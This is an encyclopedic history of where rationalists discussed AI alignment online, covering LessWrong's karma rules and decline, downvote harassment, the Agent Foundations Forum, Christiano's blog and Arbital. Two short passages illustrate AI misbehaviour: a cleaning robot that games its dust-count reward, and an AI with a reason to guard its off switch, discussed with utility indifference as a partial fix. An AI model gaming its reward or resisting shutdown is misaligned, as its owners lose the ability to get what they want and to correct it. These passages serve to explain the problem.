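# Where rationalists discussed AI alignment online, 2013 to 2021: LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum, the Alignment Newsletter and the AI Alignment Prize

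## LessWrong and the discussion of AI values before 2013

LessWrong is a community blog and forum about human rationality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer and artificial intelligence (AI) theorist, founded it in 2009, and the readers who gathered there and on a few related blogs came to call themselves rationalists. They wrote about probability, the psychology of error and how to make better decisions. They also wrote a great deal about how to give a future AI the right values, a question very few academics were then working on. Up to about 2013, LessWrong was the main public place to read and argue about that question. Activity then declined, and the discussion scattered across personal blogs, social media and small specialist sites. From 2017 on, a new team gathered much of it again on rebuilt sites with new rules.

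### Alignment and value learning

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want or value. An older name for it is "value alignment", and Yudkowsky's early term was "Friendly AI". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he tried to describe the design a benevolent machine mind would need.

The difficulty arises even with a household appliance. Suppose an engineer wants a clean floor and builds a robot that scores a point for every gram of dust it picks up. The robot can score highest by repeatedly emptying its bag onto the carpet and collecting the dust again. It follows its goal exactly, but the engineer gave it the wrong goal. The owner of a vacuum cleaner can unplug it and try again, but with a far more capable system, people might notice the mistake too late or be unable to correct it. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised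 this problem in a 1960 article, and Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet solved it.

Value learning is one proposed way around this problem. Instead of writing the values down, the designer has the AI system infer them from evidence such as people's behaviour. A household robot, for example, would watch which rooms its owner tidies and what makes her switch it off, and infer what she wants. But behaviour is imperfect evidence, because an owner who leaves crumbs under the sofa for a month may not mind them or may just be tired. To infer people's aims from their actions, a machine needs some account of how people fall short of those aims. The study of human irrationality is therefore relevant to AI values, though this was not the main reason LessWrong came to host both subjects.

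### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Yudkowsky became interested in rationality through his work on AI. In 2000 he and two others founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to create a friendly AI that could improve itself. He also ran SL4, a mailing list for people interested in superintelligent machines and similar prospects. According to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he grew exasperated with how people on the list reasoned, tried without success to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for how far to change a belief when new evidence comes in), and went quiet to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he decided to teach the reasoning skills the research required until there was a culture that could keep producing researchers. This account comes from the community's own wiki and may make events seem more orderly than they were, but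 it explains why he spent years writing about human error when his main concern was AI.

He did that writing on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky posted almost daily, and his essays, known as the Sequences, built on one another and were best read in order. An edited version, Yudkowsky's *Rationality* (2015), sorts them into six books. Most of the essays concern belief, evidence, self-deception, the use of words and the interpretation of physics, but some discuss AI, so a newcomer who started with cognitive bias and kept reading would also learn about the alignment problem. The third book has a part on goal-directed systems, which includes "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". The fifth, on what makes anything valuable, includes "Dreams of AI Design" and "Value is Fragile". In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argued that human value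 has many parts, and that a future lacking even one of them might be worth almost nothing. He posted it on 29 January 2009, according to the archive at GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to LessWrong. That was about a month before LessWrong went live.

By then AI had taken up a good deal of the blog. In November and December 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky had debated there, over dozens of posts, whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave the rest of the world behind. According to *Seq rerun and say no more of it*, a later summary of his announcement, Yudkowsky thought the blog had given too much room to the singularity (the supposed moment when self-improving machines pass beyond human understanding) and too little to rationality. When he set up LessWrong, he therefore barred discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence (machines with broad, human-like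 ability) for the first two months, until the end of April 2009. Users called these subjects "The Topics that Must not be Named", according to LessWrong's *Topic that must not be named*, and the Singularity Institute became the Institute that Must Not be Named.

After the ban lapsed, the subject returned often enough that newcomers needed an explanation. On the LessWrong Wiki's *Talk:FAQ*, users proposed that the FAQ explain how much of LessWrong was about AI risk, how much was about rationality, and how the two were related. Outsiders could also find the combination odd. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine about technology and society, covered a talk in New York in which Yudkowsky moved from cognitive biases to what he called giant risks. He used the example of the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a story more plausible as it gains detail, although each added detail can only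 make it less probable. The reporter called this "a ridiculous example" because plausible does not mean probable. The objection to the wording is fair, but adding details still cannot make a story more probable.

Sources disagree slightly about when LessWrong began because it opened in stages. According to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*, a test version went live on 26 February 2009, when only administrators could post, and ordinary users could post from 5 March. Yudkowsky's essays from Overcoming Bias seeded the new site, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. Ruben Bloom's *A brief history of LessWrong* (2019) credits the essays with attracting a large community of readers and writers, though at its peak the site had only a little over 15,000 page views a day. According to LessWrong, its busiest years were 2011 to 2013.

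### Posts, karma, Main and Discussion

The old site ran on code derived from Reddit, the link-sharing forum. Users wrote posts, commented under them, and voted posts and comments up or down. Votes on a user's posts and comments added up to that user's karma. The administrators later added a second area, Discussion, for material "not yet ready or not suitable" for a normal post, and the original blog became known as Main.

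A LessWrong user's karma determined where they could post and how many downvotes they could cast. According to the site's "About" page, users needed 2 points to post in Discussion and 20 to post in Main, so newcomers had to start by commenting. A vote counted for 1 point on a comment or Discussion post and 10 points on a Main post. Users could cast downvotes only up to four times their current karma, so those with no karma could not downvote at all. The software collapsed comments with a score of −3 or lower, and most readers never saw them.

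Editors promoted some Main posts to the front page, so casual visitors saw a filtered selection. The editors were supposed to look for substance, clear argument, good writing, popularity and importance, but few users knew how they chose. In April 2010 a user who had noticed that some high-scoring posts were never promoted asked on the LessWrong Wiki whether promotion followed a formula or was decided by "certain blessed users". The user who replied added an explanation to the list of common questions and admitted that it was vague because the policy was vague.

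More than three years later, the distinction between Main and Discussion was not much clearer. In *What is the Main/Discussion distinction, and what should it be?*, probably from the end of 2013, Chris Hallquist asked what standard a Main post had to meet. He could not tell, although he had earned more karma in the preceding thirty days than anyone else on the site. The wiki listed five considerations, such as whether a post dealt with core topics and whether it offered something new, but did not state how many a post had to satisfy. Yudkowsky had mentioned that he felt free to move a Main post to Discussion if it stayed under 5 points, a rule that Hallquist had not seen published anywhere. Commenters pointed out that some regulars read only Discussion and casual visitors saw the promoted posts, so a Main post that no editor promoted might get less attention than it would have in Discussion.

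One reader proposed promoting every post automatically once it reached 20 points. Others replied that easy material rises fastest on Reddit. One of them suggested that this happens because an upvote is pass or fail, so a post that is just good enough, quick to read and uncontroversial gets as many votes as a profound one, or more. Someone also suggested giving more weight to the votes of users with more karma, and the site adopted weighted voting after its relaunch. These were a few users' opinions, and nobody in the thread had measured anything. If upvotes did favor easy posts, technical alignment work would have been at a particular disadvantage, because much of it was decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice. One commenter described the in-depth decision theory posts in Main as "both boring and opaque to newcomers".

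### The organisations

The Singularity Institute took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Yudkowsky, a research fellow there, described it on his website as a small charity that relied mainly on individual donors. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of the same circle in 2011 and 2012, taught rationality techniques, mostly offline. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was founded in 2005. FHI sponsored the old LessWrong, with a notice that it did not necessarily endorse what people wrote there.

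The others came later and stood closer to mainstream AI research. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. OpenAI, an AI laboratory founded in 2015 with the support of Elon Musk and Sam Altman, had a safety team whose best-known alignment researcher was Paul Christiano. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, also had a safety team.

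### 2013 to 2021 in dates

Most of the dates for the following years come from the *Timeline of AI safety* and Rice's timeline. Rice's timeline is from the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | Scott Alexander, a leading LessWrong writer, starts his own blog, Slate Star Codex |
| 2014 or 2015 (accounts differ) | The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a small site for mathematical alignment work, opens |
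| 2016 | Anna Salamon, a user called Vaniver and others begin an attempt to revive LessWrong |
| December 2016 | LessWrong's administrators switch off downvoting, as a temporary measure |
| September 2017 | LessWrong 2.0, the rebuilt site, opens as a public beta |
| Late 2017 | The AI Alignment Prize, which pays cash for alignment writing, begins |
| March 2018 | The new LessWrong replaces the old one |
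| 2018 | The Alignment Newsletter, a regular summary of new research, begins |
| October 2018 | The AI Alignment Forum, where only members may post directly, launches |
| Late 2019 | LessWrong users begin the first annual review, of posts from 2018 |
| September 2021 | The LessWrong team becomes Lightcone Infrastructure |

### Four things a venue controls

A venue for alignment ideas can be any place or channel where people publish, discuss, summarise or reward them, including a newsletter or a prize as well as a forum. Whoever runs a venue has some control over who may speak, what readers see, what gets kept and what gets rewarded, though this control may be divided among several people. On the old LessWrong, thresholds in the software determined who could post where, while other users' votes and, for the front page, one or two editors determined what readers saw. Volunteers maintained the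 software, so even a change that everybody wanted might have to wait until someone had time to program it.

Forum threads drop out of view within days, and people then have the same argument again from the beginning. Yudkowsky's essays were an exception. They were brought over from the old blog, the "About" page directed newcomers to them, and readers went on working through them in order years after he had finished. The site's owners reserved the right to archive and reprint anyone's posts, but there was no comparable place for an ordinary user's argument about AI values. Such an argument lasted if other people linked to it or someone wrote it up on the wiki.

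The old LessWrong site itself rewarded writers with karma, which measured what a general readership liked. A post about nutrition, of which Hallquist had written several, could earn as much karma as a post about AI values. Users needed karma to post in Main and to cast downvotes, but it provided no income that would let them leave a job to work on alignment.

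## Why LessWrong declined and where its writers went, 2013 to 2016

Posting on LessWrong declined before readership did. The number of posts in Discussion, the area for less polished material, started to fall in 2011, while page views peaked in 2012 and fell steadily only from 2013. Activity fell fastest between 2015 and 2017. By then many of the site's best-known writers were publishing on their own blogs, Tumblr or Facebook. In 2017, while a small team was rebuilding LessWrong, users and former users argued about what had gone wrong.

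### Readers, posts and comments

Issa Rice published LessWrong's traffic record in April 2017 under the username riceissa. *LessWrong analytics (February 2009 to January 2017)* (riceissa, 2017) gives totals of 52.2 million page views and 19.7 million sessions. A page view is one loading of a page, and a session is one visit, which may include several page views. The numbers are approximate because Google Analytics estimates large totals from a sample. Rice also released the daily counts, in *LessWrong analytics post*, which add up to the yearly figures below. The last row shows the rest of the 52.2 million as a yearly average over three years.

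| Year | Page views (millions) | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.3 | 14,500 |
| 2011 | 8.4 | 23,000 |
| 2012 | 10.1 | 27,600 |
| 2013 | 8.6 | 23,600 |
| 2014 to 2016, yearly average | just under 6 | 16,000 |

These counts are much higher than those in Ruben Bloom's history of the site, where he put the peak at a little over 15,000 page views a day. The lasting fall in traffic began during 2013, although Rice dated the decline from early 2012. Page views peaked at about 970,000 in April 2012 and stayed near that level for most of a year. January 2013 had about 895,000, slightly more than January 2012, but January 2014 had about 733,000.

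Visits fell less than page views. Between May 2012 and May 2014, monthly sessions fell by a tenth, from about 271,000 to 243,000, while page views fell by a third, from 863,000 to 563,000. The average visitor opened 2.3 pages instead of 3.2. One would expect this if search engines kept sending strangers to old posts while fewer regulars came to follow discussions. The most viewed post was "Don't Get Offended", with 681,000 page views, although its score was only 32 points and no editor had promoted it. A commenter under Rice's post explained that "Don't Get Offended" ranked highly on Google for its own title. None of the twenty most viewed posts was mainly about AI, though one was the index to Yudkowsky's essays on what would make a future worth living in. Page views are therefore a poor guide to the state of the discussion about AI values.

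Bloom, who did data analysis for the team that rebuilt the site, had better evidence about the people taking part. For *Data Analysis of LW* (2019), he counted how many different users posted, commented, voted or viewed pages while logged in each month. His counts omit posts with two upvotes or fewer and all readers without an account, whose views outnumbered those of logged-in users by more than ten to one. Most of his measures peaked around 2011, then held steady or declined slowly until 2015, when what he called "The Great Decline of 2015-2017" began. By its end, hardly anyone was commenting for the first time. Bloom warned that the work was less thorough than he would have liked, though he trusted the broad picture.

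An earlier count fits his. In *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, a user called Gavin charted the number of posts in Discussion with a positive score. It had been falling since 2011, although the trend was less clear in the most recent year. The total karma that users gave out each month had been falling over the same period. He took a first look at average scores to see whether people were writing fewer but better posts, and found no sign of it.

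Comments matter most for a site where people are supposed to test one another's arguments. One reader of the charts in *History of LessWrong* (2018) suggested that comments per post, which had slowly declined, were a better sign of health than the number of posts, because people who want attention will keep posting. Another remembered days with hundreds of comments, when he had to write his own program to keep up. He found it strange that posts on AI alignment drew so few comments in 2018 compared with the old posts on decision theory, since many more people must be working on alignment than had ever worked on decision theory.

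*2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis Part Two* reports on a community survey taken in spring 2016, when the site was near its lowest point. Of those who answered, 84.6% had not commented on LessWrong in the past year, and only 24 people had commented more than once a week. More than half had never registered an account. That share was about 19 percentage points higher than in the 2014 survey, but the two surveys reached different people, because the 2016 survey was deliberately advertised on the blogs and forums to which LessWrong's users had moved.

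### Where people went

The survey drew 3,083 responses, more than twice as many as the one before. Its analysis described this as a sign that the community was healthy and had gone elsewhere. The survey was also advertised more widely, which could have produced the same increase, so the total is weak evidence of growth. The answers are better evidence of how people were spread among the new places. The 1,950 people who answered a question about where they were active could name more than one place. Of these, 832 named Slate Star Codex, 353 LessWrong, 350 the rationalist part of Tumblr, and 150 the rationalist part of Facebook. Several hundred were active in forums on Reddit, including 244 in the one attached to Slate Star Codex.

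Scott Alexander had opened Slate Star Codex in February 2013. There he could write about politics, which LessWrong's users customarily avoided, and set his own rules for comments, which had to be at least two of true, kind and necessary. In the same survey, 1,137 people said they read his blog regularly, against 239 for LessWrong. The blog came closer than anything else to giving the community common reading, but other people could only reply to him there and couldn't publish their own essays to the same readers. Some of the conversation moved to the Reddit forum, which opened in February 2014. By 2017 a weekly thread there about political and cultural quarrels was attracting several thousand posts, and one moderator thought it affected the tone of the whole forum even though the moderators worked hard to contain it.

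Other writers had the same control on a smaller scale through their personal blogs. One blogger said in 2017 that on their own site they usually banned commenters who made them feel scared and defensive, and that they would probably not want to post on LessWrong without that power. LessWrong did not let writers ban commenters from their posts. However, a personal blog had no ready-made audience, and two bloggers who disagreed had to argue across two sites, with different readers following each side.

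Tumblr hosts short posts that users pass along with their own remarks. Readers expected much less of a post there or on Facebook than of an essay in Main. Yudkowsky had moved to Facebook, where 325 people in the survey read his page regularly, more than read LessWrong. But the writing was easily lost. Oliver Habryka, the lead programmer of the rebuilt LessWrong, wrote in 2017 that he could read an excellent discussion on Facebook and forget it within a week. Even if he remembered it, the post had no title he could mention to a friend, and linking to it was awkward. That year his colleague Ben Pace preserved one such discussion by copying it to the new site as a post. The participants included Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, all regular writers on alignment.

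The discussion also became harder for newcomers to find. On the old LessWrong, someone interested in AI values could find the essays, the arguments about them and the people involved in one place. After 2013, newcomers had to learn which Facebook pages and Tumblr accounts to follow, and 192 people in the survey belonged to private groups that outsiders could not see. Anna Salamon, of the Center for Applied Rationality, later made the loss of a single place for discussion her main argument for reviving a shared site. By then, some of the more technical writers on alignment had moved to small sites of their own.

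LessWrong's own wiki attributes the decline mainly to people moving offline. It says that many core members stopped posting around 2013 because the community in the San Francisco Bay Area was growing and the demands of other projects were increasing. The survey suggests that this affected few people directly. Only 7.6% of respondents said that physical contact with other members was part of their daily life all the time, and 73% had never been to a meetup. But losing even a few people can badly hurt a site if they write its best posts.

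Only 13% of the survey's respondents wanted a successor to LessWrong to pay more attention to AI, while 31% wanted less and the rest wanted about the same. But 71% wanted more attention to outside sources. A reader who analyzed the raw answers found that people who had both read and commented on LessWrong complained about its focus on AI less often, relative to their other complaints, than everyone else did. Active users were apparently more tolerant of the subject than the larger audience. A new general site that followed its readers' preferences would probably not have brought the alignment discussion back.

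### Eugine Nier and the downvotes

The old site's voting rules assumed that people would vote honestly. In June 2014 users began to discuss a form of harassment that exploited this, in which a user went through the old comments of someone he disliked and voted them down whatever they contained. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the moderators banned the account Eugine_Nier on 3 July 2014 for doing this. Alexander described the man behind the account as an early member of the alt-right, a far-right political movement, who used the karma system against people who opposed such views.

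Because karma was a running total, a long series of downvotes could erase what someone had earned over months. A user with little karma could lose the right to post. Users could cast up to four downvotes for each point of karma they had, which kept new accounts from attacking anyone, but a regular with 1,000 points could still cast 4,000. Someone with several accounts could also easily get around the limit by having them upvote each other, since each point gained allowed four more downvotes.

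Banned users could return under new accounts because registration was free. In December 2014 users noticed that Nier had apparently come back as Azathoth123, and a year later the moderators banned another account, VoiceOfRa, for retributive downvoting. Habryka called the tools that the site had inherited from Reddit's code vastly inadequate for dealing with such accounts. In 2017 he and Raymond Arnold wrote tools for the new site that let a moderator cancel all of a user's past and future votes, see who had upvoted a post, and see the IP address behind an account. Before then, a moderator who suspected that five accounts belonged to one person had little means of proving it, and the damage to other people's karma remained after a ban.

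On 1 December 2016 the administrators switched off downvoting for everyone, which they described as temporary. This ended the harassment by downvote, but it also stopped ordinary readers from pushing down bad posts. In a 2017 discussion, one user said that downvotes had been a very good way of enforcing the custom against politics. The change also did not deal with the extra accounts themselves. Another user in the same discussion said he was much less willing to write for LessWrong when he remembered that Nier could use them to dominate a whole thread.

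### Alexander's eight causes and Habryka's reply

In 2017 Alexander listed eight causes of the decline in a Reddit comment. He said first that Yudkowsky had made decision theory, metaphysics, ethics and self-help seem like parts of one philosophy. Later writers each covered only one of these subjects, which bored readers who cared about the others. If Alexander was right, this hurt the alignment discussion in particular, because Yudkowsky's essays had led people who came for advice on clear thinking to read about AI, and a stand-alone post on decision theory could not do that.

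Several of the other causes amount to embarrassment. The site's favourite subjects attract cranks, and Alexander thought Yudkowsky had a talent for being unusual without sounding like a crank. Most of his imitators sounded either dull or like cranks, and someone always complained. The members were an odd mix of successful engineers with doctorates and lonely, clever teenagers who had finally found a group that suited them. Some of the younger ones wrote posts that read like parodies of the site, and established writers did not want to appear next to them.

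Alexander also blamed weak moderation. Nobody had spelled out the rule against politics or enforced it consistently, so people with a cause kept arriving to argue for it, and the moderators could not stop Nier. Chris Hallquist had complained in 2013 that nobody could tell what belonged in Main, and according to Alexander most people lost the confidence to post there at all. Some of those who still did so did not understand or care about the site's customs, and the software displayed their posts to everyone. In a comment under *[Meta] The Decline of Discussion*, one careful writer said that he had once published a post in Main that ended with a clearly positive score, but felt he had done something wrong because almost all the main replies were neutral or negative. The extra karma for posts in Main was evidently not enough to tempt such people back. In Discussion, a vote counted the same for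 a post as for a comment, so an hour's work on a post could earn less karma than a ten-minute reply underneath it.

The last cause on Alexander's list was a spiral that followed from the others. LessWrong got a reputation as a bad place to post, established writers left, and newcomers who did not know about the reputation made up a growing share of users, which confirmed it. He thought the projects to revive LessWrong addressed this spiral and the underuse of Main but ignored everything that had caused them, and he expected the projects to fail.

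Habryka accepted most of the description but disagreed about what it meant. He argued that embarrassing posts are normal wherever people are learning. For example, an average physics undergraduate would give a naive answer about how to do research, but at a university hardly anyone else has to read it. He had interviewed many of LessWrong's top commenters and found that they had usually needed three to six months before they felt comfortable commenting often, and six to eight months before they posted often. A site that takes in beginners will therefore always contain a lot of poor writing. He thought the old site's mistake was showing that writing to everyone. Editors had stopped promoting posts, and Discussion listed the newest posts first, so readers had no easy way to see only the good material. He also doubted that Yudkowsky was irreplaceable, and named half a dozen people, including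 Alexander, who could write sensibly on the same subjects.

Habryka thought the root cause was that nobody had the motivation, the authority and the resources to maintain the site. He thought any online community would decay under those conditions, so he asked why anyone had expected LessWrong to last. Even a small change, such as letting users post links to other sites, could take three weeks of asking permission and hiring a contractor who first had to understand the old code. He admitted that he had contributed to the problem by putting off work on LessWrong for months, vaguely hoping that Arbital, another website project, would solve its problems, though the people behind Arbital had never promised to. Alexandros, the user whose data Gavin had charted, had similarly complained that the page had three organisations' logos at the top and that he could not tell which of them owned the site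 or who was in charge.

Neither Alexander nor Habryka was neutral, though that does not make either of them wrong. Alexander had left and built a much larger readership on his own, so it was natural for him to attribute the decline to the loss of a single gifted author. Habryka was asking users to support a team that had just obtained the money and authority he said the old site had lacked.

Other users' explanations had less to do with how the site was run. Alexandros thought a shared blog was bound to fail because strong writers like their independence, and he wanted LessWrong to become a page of links to their separate blogs. JenniferRM, replying to Habryka, thought the site had lost insightful, unusual and rather lazy people who argued for fun. She connected their departure with a wider retreat from long debates on the internet and with the arrival of people who wanted to pull the site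 towards their own political causes.

### How the explanations fit the dates

LessWrong kept growing after Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in 2009, and its page views almost doubled between 2010 and 2012. He was still bringing in readers with *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction that he published in instalments from February 2010 to March 2015. In the 2016 survey, 26% of respondents had found LessWrong through the story, more than through any other source. The last chapter came out in the year that the steep decline described by Bloom began. If the site depended on the story for new users, it would then have run short of them, and the near absence of first-time commenters before the relaunch is consistent with that. No published figure shows how many new users the story brought in each year, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the dates better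 than the claim that the site faded because Yudkowsky had stopped writing essays.

Monthly page views first fell clearly below those of a year earlier in March 2013, the month after Slate Star Codex opened. People had been posting less in Discussion since 2011, so the new blog cannot have started the decline. Alexander's departure probably made it worse, because many readers followed him. The wiki attributes the decline to core members being busy with the Bay Area community and new projects. This explanation concerns the same year and some of the same people, so yearly totals cannot separate the two effects.

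The Nier affair came too late to have started the decline. By the time users began discussing it in June 2014, posting had been falling for about three years and page views for more than a year. It may have contributed to the collapse after 2015, when banned users were returning and moderators could do little about them. The suspension of downvoting came when activity was already near its lowest, so it can hardly have caused the decline.

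Volunteers and part-time contractors had also looked after the site while it was growing, so a lack of staff cannot by itself explain why growth turned into decline. It does explain why problems that users had noticed years earlier were still there in 2016. The relaunch partly tested Habryka's theory, since a team with money and authority then took over. Posting, voting and viewing recovered considerably, but *Data Analysis of LW* shows that commenting stayed far below its old level. At least part of the loss therefore had some other cause, and JenniferRM's account of people who had enjoyed arguing and drifted away would fit. Bloom's own, similar guess was that people later used Facebook for some of what they had once done on LessWrong.

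The remaining explanations are the embarrassment and the fear of posting in Main. Neither has a starting date, and both reinforce themselves, since every good writer who leaves makes the site a little less attractive to the next. That kind of decline starts slowly and then speeds up, as the one in Bloom's figures did. But the same would happen if nobody were embarrassed, and readers and writers simply left because the other group was leaving. When the survey asked what would bring people back, respondents overwhelmingly said better content, which readers would want under any of these explanations. Only the writers who left could say why they had stopped, and two-thirds of respondents had never posted on LessWrong.

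## Separate sites for alignment writing, 2014 to 2018

As LessWrong declined, people writing about AI alignment began to use three other sites. MIRI opened a forum for mathematical work, Paul Christiano published his ideas on his own blog, and Yudkowsky planned Arbital, a website for explaining difficult subjects. Each suited its users better than LessWrong did, but readers could no longer follow all the arguments in one place.

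### The Agent Foundations Forum

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum opened to the public on 18 March 2015, the date of MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015). Before that, anyone could read it but only a few people could post, which may be why some accounts date it to 2014. Many early users came from a closed email group on decision theory, and others had written about the subject on LessWrong. According to the forum post *Welcome new contributors* (2015), MIRI wanted a place for serious mathematical collaboration that outsiders could find and join, unlike a private mailing list.

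*New forum for MIRI research* (2015), the announcement on LessWrong, explained why MIRI did not send these people back there. When MIRI directed academic researchers to LessWrong, they wondered why the site with the decision theory posts also had people discussing polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter. Benja Fallenstein, Alice Monday and Elliott Jin wrote the code for the new forum, which was plain but could display mathematical notation.

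Only members chosen by the administrators could post freely. With advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, the organisers planned a system of stages for everyone else. A non-member could log in with a Facebook account and post a link to an essay on their own blog, but at first only they and the members would see the link. After one member clicked "Like", members could reply, and after a second Like the link would become visible to everyone. The administrators would invite non-members who kept posting good work of their own to join.

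Only members could give Likes, so nobody could gain them by creating extra accounts, as Eugine Nier had apparently done with karma on the old LessWrong. But newcomers also depended for Likes on a small group of people who already agreed about which problems mattered.

MIRI's research agenda determined the forum's subjects. They included logical uncertainty (how confident a reasoner should be in a mathematical statement it has not yet proved or disproved), corrigibility (the property of an AI system that lets its makers correct it or switch it off), decision theory and value learning. General progress in AI, effective altruism and human rationality were off topic unless a writer connected them to one of the forum's subjects.

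Within days of the launch, Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and a colleague had each written a digest of recent work, with links. MIRI recommended all three in its *April 2015 newsletter* as summaries of much of what members had done before the forum opened. One covered corrigibility and a related idea called utility indifference. If an AI system expects 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off first, it has a reason to guard the switch. Under utility indifference, the designer also gives it 10 points if it is switched off, so it gains nothing by resisting. This solves only part of the problem, because the system also has no reason to keep the switch working. The digests let newcomers learn about such ideas and their difficulties without reading months of posts or having belonged to the email group.

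Members also wrote their posts as plain text, with formulas in LaTeX, the typesetting system that mathematicians use. One member, commenting on *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* (2018), the announcement of a successor site, said this had let him write essays in his usual editor and paste them into the forum with little extra work. He also wanted to be able to copy long passages back out, because he expected some of his essays to end up in academic papers.

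The forum had few contributors, but they included people outside MIRI's staff. In 2017 Dai named eight contributors besides Christiano as people who knew MIRI's research well. Three of them, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Sam Eisenstat, had recently joined MIRI. They might have joined without the forum, but it gave them a public place to show their ability.

### The argument over what to leave out

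The first version of the forum's rules excluded anything that nobody could yet usefully formalise or model mathematically. On the day of the launch, a reader objected in the comments under the LessWrong announcement that researchers often have to work through informal examples before they know what to formalise, and that the rule might encourage people to dress up vague ideas in symbols. The organiser agreed and changed the wording to exclude only "non-technical philosophizing".

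Another commenter was angry that the forum excluded artificial intelligence and machine learning as subjects. He called it an ivory tower and said he would not take part. The organiser replied that people could discuss the latest AI techniques in plenty of other places. The commenter answered that people had nowhere to discuss practical safety together with AI, and that it was a mistake to think the two could be separated.

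A researcher working for MIRI while studying for a master's degree in AI then tried to define which posts were on topic. A post explaining why deep learning could or could not learn human values would be on topic, but a report on how well deep learning did at standard tasks would not. The researcher thought it made sense to solve the problem first for a machine with unlimited computing power. Such a machine could use Solomonoff induction, an ideal prediction method that considers every program that might have produced the data, which no real computer can do. Researchers could then ask whether a practical method, such as deep learning, predicted well enough to replace it.

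The critic thought companies such as Google and Facebook probably had recommendation systems that were showing whisky advertisements to alcoholics. He argued that building one that respected its makers' values would help people immediately and teach researchers something about the larger problem. He said that theory and practice have almost always advanced together. He also expected the first machine with general intelligence within ten to fifteen years, so a theory that was useful only when nearly complete might arrive too late. The researcher replied that a small demonstration of value learning would be welcome on the forum, and that Alan Turing had worked out the basics of computer science before there were general-purpose computers. Others pointed out that Charles Babbage had designed one for practical purposes about a century before Turing.

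Neither side persuaded the other, but the exchange clarified MIRI's bet that answers for an idealised machine would still be useful for real ones. The critic could challenge this bet because he was writing on LessWrong, where any registered user could comment. On the new forum, the public would have seen his comment only if two members had liked it, and the organisers regarded discussion of the forum itself as usually off topic.

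By July 2018 the people responsible for the forum partly agreed with his complaint. *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta* described agent foundations as one approach among several and argued that researchers with different approaches needed to be in contact. It also said the site was somewhat hard to maintain and its design made it harder to bring in new researchers. The LessWrong team had a reason to emphasise these faults, because it was about to offer its own software as a replacement, but it had discussed the plan with the forum's team for months. The AI Alignment Forum replaced the old site that autumn. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) promised that old posts would move to the new site and old links would still work.

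### Christiano's blog

Paul Christiano first worked on MIRI's approach, then gradually moved towards methods based on machine learning. He published his ideas at ai-alignment.com, a blog hosted on Medium. Some posts set out whole proposals, such as ALBA, while others dealt with a single obstacle. The proposals' central idea was to make an AI system more capable by organising many copies of a human-like reasoner.

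On his blog, Christiano could write about whatever he wanted, at his own pace. He did not have to persuade an administrator that machine learning was on topic, and he could publish a half-finished idea and correct it later. But readers who wanted to argue with him in front of other alignment researchers usually had to do it elsewhere. Members of the Agent Foundations Forum, to which Christiano also contributed, could link to Medium essays and discuss them there. Other replies appeared on LessWrong and the EA Forum, often under posts about something else, so someone who read only the blog would have missed them.

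Readers could also miss Christiano's changes of mind. In March 2016 he wrote a post about a problem he then considered especially serious. He later added notes saying that by the end of the year it no longer seemed the most serious one, and that two other parts of his plan looked uncertain. Dai found the notes when he reread the post in 2017. He took them to mean that Christiano now thought the whole approach was harder than he had before, and told a colleague about them in case the colleague had read only the original version.

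### Arbital

Arbital was the most ambitious of the three sites. Yudkowsky proposed it in the summer of 2014 to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who turned him down because so many similar projects had failed. Andreev changed his mind in January 2015. Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code. Andreev later published a history of the project, which Yudkowsky and two former colleagues had checked, but he warned that his dates were approximate.

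Yudkowsky and Andreev wanted Arbital to start as a better Wikipedia. A Wikipedia article covers a subject for all readers, but each Arbital page would explain one concept, and the site would combine pages into a course suited to what a reader already knew. Authors marked which concepts each page taught and which it required, so a reader who wanted to understand Bayes' theorem but had never met conditional probability would get the page on conditional probability first. Holding the cursor over a link showed a short summary of the linked page. Once the explanations worked, they meant to add debates, notifications, ratings and a karma system. Yudkowsky set out the design in an unpublished 55-page document.

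Arbital's main subject was supposed to be AI safety, and Yudkowsky wrote many pages on alignment for it. One reader thought these pages gave people a more concrete understanding of the problem than almost anything else, including Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. But the team feared that a site about AI safety written mostly by one man would never gain wide acceptance, so in 2016 they concentrated on mathematics.

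Many people told the Arbital team that they would love to read intuitive explanations of mathematics, but very few wanted to write them. At its height Arbital had about a dozen regular writers and 50 to 200 readers a day, most of whom came from Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem. One mathematician the team approached said he enjoyed writing on a question-and-answer site, where people asked him questions and soon thanked him for his answers and upvoted them. On Arbital, he said, he would have to choose a topic himself and write for nobody in particular.

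Andreev and two colleagues, Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar, took over the direction of Arbital from Yudkowsky in the second half of 2016 and turned it towards discussion. Users could now state a claim on its own page, and others could vote on how probable they thought it was. Early in 2017 Andreev burned out and took a month off. When he came back, he no longer believed in the plan. Rogstad and Zolayvar left, and Andreev spent the rest of the year trying to turn the site into a blogging network for mathematicians before he gave up and began to close the company.

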